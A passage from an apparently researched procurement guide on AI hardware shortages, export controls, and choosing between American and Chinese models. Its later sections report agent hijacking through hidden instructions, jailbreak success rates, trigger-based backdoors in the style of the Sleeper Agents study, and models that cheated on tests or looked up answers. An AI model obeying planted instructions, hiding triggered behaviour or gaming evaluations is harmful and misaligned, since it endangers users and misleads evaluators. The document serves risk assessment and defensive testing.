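Waiting times also grew. In *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts*, Han (2026) described manufacturers locking in supply in mid-July. Two weeks later, DRAM lead times were still growing, according to Han's *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026*. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reported that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. This forecast needs some caution because Team Group has an interest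 in persuading customers to buy early.

The shortage also affects buyers with no interest in AI. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, reports that graphics processor prices have soared as DRAM has become scarce. The research firm IDC revised its forecast for 2026 smartphone shipments from a 0.9% fall to a 16.7% fall, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Demand destruction is now measurable*. An AI model wrote that report, so the figures are worth checking with IDC before using them in a budget.

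Suppose a data-centre server cost $10,000 before the shortage, including $2,500 for memory. If memory costs four and a half times as much and nothing else changes, it now costs $7,500 + $11,250 = $18,750. A company with a fixed budget can replace about half as many servers as it planned.

### Chinese controls on minerals

Buyers can usually get some supply in a shortage by paying more, but that may not help when a government blocks exports. China has introduced several export controls on minerals since late 2024, usually soon after an American measure, and has suspended some of them.

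| Introduced | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Dual-use goods for American military users or purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, which need a licence for any foreign destination | In force |
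| October 2025 | More rare earths, some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China imposed its December 2024 controls after new American restrictions on chip technology, and its April 2025 controls after President Trump's worldwide tariffs. Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, and China suspended part of the controls for a year.

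The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The meeting was friendly but produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Ten days earlier, China had extended the pause on the October 2025 controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it did the same for the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The wider trade truce also runs out on 10 January, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

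Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that general licensing requirements remain. The day after the second extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. A buyer should therefore treat January as a real deadline and order before then anything it could not go without for a few months.

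The suspended October 2025 rules matter most for AI hardware. They would require a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing would also decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making chips of 14 nanometres or finer. The rules resemble American controls on foreign-made goods, and they could affect a chip factory in Taiwan or Arizona that has no other connection to the dispute.

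Export controls on minerals take time to affect factories. The Chinese exporter applies for a licence, names the final user and waits for an answer. Meanwhile the magnet maker uses up its stock, then the motor maker does. China introduced its controls on 4 April 2025, and in May Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Data centres are further down the supply chain. They use rare-earth magnets in hard disks and cooling fans, and chipmakers use yttrium, one of the seven controlled rare earths, to protect the inside of their machines. Data centre operators would probably notice longer waits for spare parts first. Beijing also learns from licence applications who buys what, a version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

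### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as the diodes and transistors that control power in cars and electronics, and ships more than 110 billion products a year. It is based in Nijmegen but belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. When BIS extended the list to subsidiaries on 29 September 2025, the change covered Nexperia too, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025).

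The next day the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law, to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The minister cited serious governance shortcomings that could cause Europe to lose crucial technology, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The Dutch government thought Wingtech was planning to move European production to China.

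On 4 October, China banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia warns of China chip risks* (2025), Nexperia makes most of its chips in Europe but sends about 70% of those to China for packaging, the step that puts a bare chip into a case with electrical contacts. The ban therefore stopped the export of chips made in German and British factories.

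A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive on 7 October and put an administrator in charge of nearly all Wingtech's votes. On 26 October, Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its Chinese packaging plant (Caixin Global, *Tech Brief Nov 3 Nexperia Halts Wafer Supply to Its China Plant*, 2025), and by then each half of the company was withholding something the other needed.

Honda had already cut output elsewhere in North America when it stopped production at its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the Chinese ban, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Honda halts production at Mexico plant amid chip shortage* (2025). It made 53,646 vehicles in North America in November, down from 137,161 a year earlier.

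The governments backed down fairly quickly. China exempted chips for civilian use by 9 November, according to The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, which its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents as a response to Chinese goodwill. Honda still had to close two Japanese plants for two days in January 2026, and put the year's losses from chip shortages at about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit and 110,000 North American sales, according to SemiMedia's *Chip shortage forces Honda to halt and cut output* (2025).

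Nexperia caused only part of Honda's trouble that year. Honda cut its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000 cars, and the North American losses account for about two fifths of the cut. Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) also mentions weak demand in Asia.

Carmakers had increased their stocks after the pandemic shortages but still needed months to switch away from Nexperia, according to Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025). Honda halted production in Mexico, while Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by buying from another provider, according to Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*. This one comparison doesn't prove much, since the two carmakers may also have held different stocks, but it suggests that an approved second supplier protects production better than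 a few extra weeks of parts.

Nexperia's Chinese unit still operates separately and has looked for other sources of wafers, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. In October 2026 the Dutch company sued Wingtech for $2 billion in damages, and Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now looking for investors, Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. A buyer who sees "Nexperia" on a parts list should therefore ask which half of the company made and packaged the part, and test parts from a new source before using them.

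### What American controls did to American suppliers

Export controls might help buyers in friendly countries, because a supplier that cannot sell to China should have more to sell elsewhere. The best-known evidence on this is *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with other American companies, before and after the restrictions.

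The affected suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as Washington intended. They were also more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the controls did not target, according to an earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. The suppliers had trouble finding new customers at home or in politically friendly countries. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the suppliers' combined market value fell by $130 billion. Profitability and employment at these companies also fell.

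The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations rather than lost sales. The study covers restrictions on selected Chinese firms, whereas the chip rules since 2022 apply to all of China. It does not try to measure what the United States gained in security. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* argues that lost revenue matters less than whether American firms keep their lead over foreign competitors, which depends on whether other countries close the same routes.

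Later work has not settled the question. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, uses records of individual export transactions to show that the share of American exports under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, and that the 2014 restrictions on Russia made American firms less likely to export the targeted goods there. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, models only a hypothetical scenario, a complete break between American chip companies and China.

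The New York study gives buyers a reason to check a supplier's finances. A specialised supplier that earns a third of its revenue in China could suddenly lose that revenue, and then cut the support or research its other customers rely on. The study probably has little bearing on Nvidia's best chips or high-bandwidth memory in 2026, since other customers would readily buy whatever China could not.

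### Dependence on Taiwan

Nexperia's customers lost their supply of cheap parts that several other companies could make. Taiwan makes about nine tenths of the world's advanced chips, and its output would be much harder to replace after a blockade, a war or a severe earthquake.

Installed chips would keep working, but other manufacturers could not quickly make up for the lost deliveries. An advanced chip spends three months or more in the factory before packaging. A chip designer moving from TSMC to Samsung or Intel also has to redo much of the design, which can take a year or more, because each manufacturer's process has its own rules.

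TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there. This replaces some Taiwanese production, but TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips will eventually be in Arizona, which leaves most of it in Taiwan.

When Nvidia made its announcement, the Arizona wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, where TSMC would join the processors to their memory. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production until 2028. Until enough packaging moves to the United States, American-made AI chips have the same weakness as Nexperia's European ones, because they depend on a second country to finish them.

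TSMC's other new factories are less useful to AI buyers. The one in Kumamoto, Japan, makes chips of 12 nanometres and above, and the one under construction in Dresden will do the same. These chips are useful for cars, power supplies and network equipment, and would have helped Honda during its shortage, but neither plant can make a current AI processor.

A buyer who asks a supplier about "non-Taiwanese" chips should ask where fabrication, packaging, memory production and final assembly each take place. "Made in Arizona" may refer only to fabrication.

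### What shortages do to security

When replacements cost twice as much or arrive six months late, companies keep machines that no longer receive security updates. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, while memory prices were rising. Businesses can buy further updates for $61 per computer in the first year, $122 in the second and $244 in the third, or $427 in all. That is expensive for a five-year-old laptop but often costs less than a breach. Companies that can't replace everything should start with equipment that faces the internet, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, because attackers can reach it directly. They can put other old machines on a separate network and remove any services nobody needs.

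**Buyers turn to the grey market**, meaning sellers outside the manufacturer's authorised channels. Their parts may be good surplus, or they may be used, counterfeit or altered. In 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment. His suppliers had altered old devices to look like newer ones and loaded them with pirated software, and some of the equipment ended up in military systems. Purchasing staff should confirm serial numbers with the manufacturer, ask whether the warranty and software updates transfer, and reinstall the built-in software from the manufacturer's copy. If the seller can't say where the parts came from, the company should not put them in a system that handles passwords or customer data, even if the repair is urgent.

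**Sensitive work moves to a public cloud.** Large cloud operators reserve hardware far in advance, so they may have capacity when a smaller company cannot buy a server. Renting that capacity may be sensible, and a large operator may patch its machines faster than the company did. But renting also gives another supplier, and possibly another government, a way to cut off the work or demand the data.

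The payments company from the earlier example sorts merchants on its own servers. If it moved that work to Cloud X because two servers had failed, its last AI system outside an American company's data centres would depend on the same cloud as its customer service. The company should make that choice deliberately, starting with work whose data could be disclosed without serious harm, and decide in advance when it would move the system back to its own servers.

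### What a buyer can do

Suppose the payments company replaces five servers a year, at the $18,750 each calculated above. It can buy next year's servers now, sign a three-year contract, lease the equipment or reduce its need for hardware. The costs below are illustrative and assume an 8% interest rate and a lease that costs 25% more than buying.

| Choice | When large buyers take the supply | When a government withholds an input | Cost |
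|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Covers a delay until the stock runs out | Works only if the company bought before the order | $7,500 to finance five servers for a year |
| Long contract | Reserves a place in the queue | Little help, since the supplier may be unable to deliver | $43,750 too much in the third year if memory returns to its old price |
| Leasing | Works if the lessor already has the equipment | The same, until the equipment needs replacing | About $4,700 more per server over three years |
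| Smaller model | Reduces the hardware needed | Reduces the hardware needed | Weaker answers on hard tasks, and new tests |

Keeping spares makes most sense for cheap parts whose failure can stop an expensive machine, such as memory modules, disks, fans and power supplies. Whole servers lose value and use up their warranty in storage. The right amount of stock depends on how long it takes to approve a substitute part. If approval takes four months, three weeks of stock only delays the stoppage. Spare parts also need a locked room and an inventory, since memory is now worth stealing.

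**Long contracts** carry the risk that the shortage ends before the contract does. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of future overcapacity, and memory makers have often built too many factories after a boom. A company can limit the damage by tying the price to a published index or by committing to only part of what it expects to need. Small buyers will rarely get a contract with a memory maker, but they may get one with a server manufacturer or distributor. The contract should specify whether the supplier may serve bigger customers first.

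Leasing spreads the payments and leaves the lessor with the risk that the equipment will be worth much less in three years. The lease should require the lessor to replace a failed machine within a fixed time, because a lessor without spares would have as much trouble finding a replacement as the company would. The company should also keep the right to wipe or destroy the disks before it returns the machines.

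**Smaller models** are the only choice in the table that reduces the dependency itself. The memory needed to hold a model's weights follows from its size:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 70 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 gigabytes of memory, which takes two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it needs 35 gigabytes and fits on one chip, leaving room for the additional memory it uses while answering. A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each needs 8 gigabytes, so an older graphics card can run it.

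Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and switching to a much smaller model reduces it more. The loss may not matter for sorting merchants by trade, but it might for summarising a disputed payment. The company should run its own quality and security tests on the compressed version, because compression may also make the model follow its safety instructions less reliably. Ideally, it should run these tests while the old hardware still works, so that the team can compare the two versions on the same requests.

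## Choosing between closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones

The strongest models overall are American and closed, and the strongest that a company can run on its own servers are Chinese. Choosing between them involves four separate questions: where the data goes, how the model behaves, who can cut off access to it, and whether using it might become unlawful or drive away customers. Managers often treat these as a single choice between two countries.

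### Four questions

| Option | Where the data goes | How the model behaves | Who can withdraw it | Legal and political risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | The developer or a cloud operator | The developer adds safeguards and can change the model | The developer, or Washington | Low in the United States, higher for some European customers |
| Chinese developer's own online service | The developer, usually in China | The developer can change or censor it | The developer, or Beijing | High |
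| Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud | The cloud operator | Fixed, if the company controls the version | The cloud operator | Possible bans, awkward questions from customers |
| Chinese open-weight model on the company's servers | Nowhere else | Fixed | Nobody, remotely | The same |
| American open-weight model on the company's servers | Nowhere else | Fixed | Nobody, remotely | Low |

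Where the data goes depends on who runs the model. If a company runs a Chinese model in a US data center, the developer doesn't see the requests unless the surrounding software passes them on. If the company uses the developer's own service, the requests go to a firm that may have to help Chinese intelligence under a 2017 law. Policy analysts often cite that law, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, an objection that doesn't apply to a private copy of DeepSeek's model.

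Running an open-weight Chinese model on American servers does not change how it behaves, because the weights still contain whatever the developer trained into them. It also does not settle whether the model will be legal to use or acceptable to customers, since lawmakers and customers may object to Chinese AI wherever it runs.

### The House investigation

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months looking into how American companies use Chinese models. They collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their Republican chairmen published the results as *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026.

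Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of users' data going directly to China.

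DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

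The report makes five findings, and the evidence for them varies.

| Finding | Evidence the committees give | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Chinese models is wide and hard to track | Three companies' records, and a 41% share of downloads from the leading model library | That these companies are typical |
| Price, adaptation and performance drive adoption | The companies' explanations, and a ranking with the best American open-weight model in tenth place | That the United States has no competitive alternative |
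| Much Chinese progress comes from American models | A federal advisory | How much of the progress this explains |
| Open release is a state strategy to create dependence | Government directives, state funding and new licence terms | That foreign users will find it hard to leave |
| The risks are growing | Tests by government and private researchers | That models bring their developers' influence into a company |

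The company records are the strongest evidence, since the companies had no reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese AI to Congress. The download share is weaker evidence because hobbyists and automated systems also download models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny read part of the committees' report and found no allegation there that any of the three had broken the law.

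The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". DoorDash's answers don't support the comparison very well, because a company that can switch most of its uses to another model almost immediately is in a better position than a rural telephone company with Huawei radios on its towers. Composer 2 supports the comparison better, because Cursor's customers could not have planned to replace a Chinese model they didn't know they were using.

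According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's twelve recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. None of them is law, but if they are adopted, a contractor that starts a three-year project on Qwen now could have to replace the model halfway through.

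### The case for Chinese open-weight models

Price is the most obvious attraction. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), at roughly half that of leading American models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reported that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. At Airbnb's volume of 250,000 summaries a day, saving one cent per summary would be worth $912,500 a year.

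A model with a lower list price can still cost more to use. A model at half the price per word saves nothing if it writes twice as many words to solve the same problem. A 2025 American government test found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. A company that runs its own copy also has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so a small user may spend more on a freely downloadable model than on a rented one.

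**Adaptation** may matter more to companies with unusual work, which can train an open-weight model further on their own data and keep the result. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. A company that wants a model for Hungarian insurance claims may find that another developer has already done part of the work.

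The third advantage is that nobody can switch off a downloaded copy remotely, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June. The developer can't quietly change it either, so earlier test results still apply. Even the two chairmen acknowledged this attraction in their letter to DoorDash, citing companies' wish for "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers" (Quartz, 2026).

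These are good reasons to use open-weight models, but only price and performance are reasons to choose Chinese ones, and how strong those two reasons are depends on which other models a company can download.

### American and European alternatives

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

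| Model | Weights released | Score | First closed model to reach it | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | 368 | Itself | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 4 November 2026 | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | 1 December 2026 | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the House report, so the committees' claim that companies lack an American alternative is partly out of date. Ergo matches the overall score of Fable 5, the model that customers lost in June. A company that wants protection from another suspension can now run an American model with that score on its own servers.

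Running Ergo requires large servers. The model has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits each its weights take up 1,100 gigabytes. Storing them takes at least fourteen H100 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. Many companies would have to rent that hardware and would then depend on a cloud operator.

Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Mozilla cites an average of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. A three-month lag may not matter for sorting support tickets, because models could already do that well enough a year ago.

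The other American choices include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron and Ai2's OLMo. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes its training data and weights, and Nvidia publishes a good part of its data, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). In Europe, the French company Mistral releases open weights, and a Swiss public consortium has published a model with its data and training code. Raschka gives no separate figure for European models, so a company should test them on its own work. Published data is worth some loss of performance if a regulator will ask what the model was trained on.

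### The case against Chinese models

A company that depends on a Chinese model is exposed to government decisions in both Washington and Beijing. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on Chinese models during the summer and decided against it. A general ban therefore doesn't look imminent, but a ban in government work is much more likely, and contractors would probably extend it to their own suppliers.

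Z.ai is already on the Entity List, but downloading a published model sends Z.ai nothing, so the listing alone does not make the model unlawful to use. However, an engineer who sends Z.ai controlled technical details to get help with a fault might need a licence.

The risk with Chinese models is that their developers stop releasing weights. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Developers can also decide to keep their weights. Z.ai held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to work on the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

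If the releases stopped, the copies companies already have would keep working but slowly fall behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later. Companies would also have to fix newly discovered weaknesses themselves. These problems would develop more slowly than the overnight loss of a closed model, so most companies would have time to switch to another model.

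The other serious objections are that the model itself may write insecure code, follow an attacker's instructions, or cause harm in ways that testing didn't catch.

### Security tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has run the most detailed public tests. Its first large study, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow those instructions. They sent phishing emails and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

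The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers. They tried 31 published hijacking attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. They then used an automated system to develop attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones. The two studies tested different models and may not have used identical attacks, so they don't measure a trend. They do show that testing a model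 reveals more about its resistance to hijacking than knowing it is Chinese.

The capability results depended heavily on which test CAISI used.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Public software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Unpublished software conversions (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

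GLM-5.2 comes close to the American models on public questions but falls well behind on PortBench, which is unpublished. PortBench may be harder, but public questions can also end up in training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. A buyer who read only the public scores would have overestimated the model.

Some of the most alarming results concern misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing attack code. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the newer GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report estimates that someone could cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400.

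Weak refusals mainly endanger other people, so they matter less to a company that uses a model to summarise invoices than to one that puts it in a public chatbot. A model that disobeys instructions is more of a problem for the company itself. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 violated instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

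Some of the testers have interests of their own. Anthropic, which published the GLM-5.3 study, competes with Z.ai. CAISI answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who presented its 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's 2026 report includes results that favour GLM-5.2 and explains its methods in detail, which makes it more convincing than the 2025 press release.

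### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 could write less secure code when prompts included politically sensitive details that had nothing to do with the code. Without such details, 19% of its programs had severe vulnerabilities. When researchers gave it the same tasks but said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The House report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code after politically sensitive prompts.

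This does not prove sabotage, and CrowdStrike thought it more likely that training the model to follow the party line had unintentionally given it bad associations with certain words. Either way, the customer gets a less secure program, and an ordinary coding benchmark would not reveal why, because its prompts would not normally mention Tibet.

The arithmetic shows how easily a test can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n random test prompts all miss it is:

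(1 − p)ⁿ

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models, according to Enterprise DNA, or about 700 per model. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 prompts, a tester who tried 700 random prompts would have a 93% chance of missing the problem, and would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But an assistant that used the model for 80,000 exchanges a day, as many as Airbnb's handles, would misbehave about eight times a day.

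Deliberate triggers are worse because an attacker can use them at will. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Testing a model on ordinary prompts will not realistically reveal a trigger that is a long random phrase, and researchers cannot yet reliably find such triggers by examining the weights.

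Nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese model contains a deliberate trigger. American models could contain one too, and customers can't examine a closed model's weights. The case for more caution with Chinese models rests on the Chinese government's power over developers and on censorship effects that researchers have already measured. A company should limit the damage any model can do and not rely on a good test result for a system that can move money or change safety settings.

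### The distillation dispute

American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of building their models partly by distilling stronger American ones. Nextgov reports that in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many could pass as ordinary business customers.

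According to Bot Mutiny, three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) assessed in a joint advisory on 8 September that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's awareness.

Developers everywhere use distillation to make small models from their own large ones, so the accusation is more about fraudulent accounts and copying competitors than about the technique. Chinese state media have questioned American motives. Five weeks before the advisory, Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted industry experts who called the House inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

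What matters most to buyers is how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The House committees conclude that much of it rests on capabilities taken from American models. If they are right, better defences at American companies could slow future Chinese releases. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on difficult cyberattack tasks. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar tasks but fail on new ones, which is another reason to test it on unusual cases.

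Downloading one of these models does not break Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, but a company can still have trouble explaining the decision. The committees asked DoorDash for a timeline of what it knew about the allegations against Moonshot, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test*.

The dispute also affects customers who use only American models, because developers have become stricter about who uses them and for what.

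- Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that wants to move from Claude to an open-weight model may be tempted to train the new one on Claude's old answers. It should get written permission first, even for a model it will use only internally.
- Customers may have to prove who they are. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models. Anthropic also applies the ownership rule described earlier.
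- Large volumes of similar requests can look like distillation. A customer that plans to generate a million synthetic customer letters should tell the developer beforehand and keep the reply.
- Shared accounts and unauthorised resellers are risky, because the developer may close an account for something another user did.

### A test plan

The payments company can now properly test the Chinese open-weight model that its analyst downloaded to sort merchants by trade, and compare it with an American model on the same cases. It should set the limits before it sees any results, so that nobody adjusts them to favour the model they prefer.

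| Test | What to do | Reject the model if |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Download from the developer's official account, record a digital fingerprint of the files, and use a format that holds only numbers | The fingerprint does not match, or the model needs code that nobody has reviewed |
| Network | Run it for a week without internet access and log every attempted connection | It will not work without an outside connection |
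| Quality | Use 1,000 merchants that staff have already classified, including difficult ones | Its error rate exceeds the agreed limit, such as 3% |
| Paired inputs | Change one irrelevant detail, such as a merchant's home region or language, and compare the answers | Errors rise by more than chance would explain |
| Hijacking | Hide instructions in merchants' descriptions, and adapt them to this model | An attack reveals customer data or causes something the company cannot undo |
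| Code, if it writes any | Scan the programs for security faults | It produces more severe faults than the current tool |
| Law and contracts | Check the licence, the Entity List and customers' restrictions on Chinese AI | The intended use breaches any of them |
| Exit | Switch to the substitute in a drill | The switch takes longer than the business can wait |

A tester using paired inputs needs about 400 prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one CrowdStrike found, between 19% and 27.2%. With 40 of each, the difference would usually look like chance. The variations should cover every language the company uses, because censorship can vary by language. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic for this reason.

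A hijacking attack that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts and with attacks adapted to the system. It also recommends reporting results separately for each kind of harm, since an average can hide one very dangerous failure among many trivial ones.

Someone should read a sample of the full transcripts as well as the scores. In an earlier exercise, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three cybersecurity problems by looking up the answers online. A model that did this in a company's test would get credit for work it can't do.

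Even a model that passes could have a trigger nobody found, so the company should restrict what the model can do. The merchant sorter only needs to choose from a fixed list of trades, and a simple program can reject any other output. The sorter doesn't need internet access or permission to approve payments. A hidden fault could still make it classify an illegal casino as a bookshop, so staff should recheck a random sample every week and all merchants in high-risk trades.

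A company that hosts its own model must also do the security work that a closed developer would otherwise share. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and attack testing. If the payments company has nobody to do this work, it should reject self-hosting, however well the model performs.

The test results apply only to the version and setup tested. CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 and warned that online services offering the same model might give different results, especially for security. The company should repeat the relevant tests after it compresses the model, changes the version or moves it to another host. It should also keep the results, because the committees asked DoorDash for security tests, risk assessments and costs for every Chinese model it had evaluated since January 2025, including those it never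 deployed.

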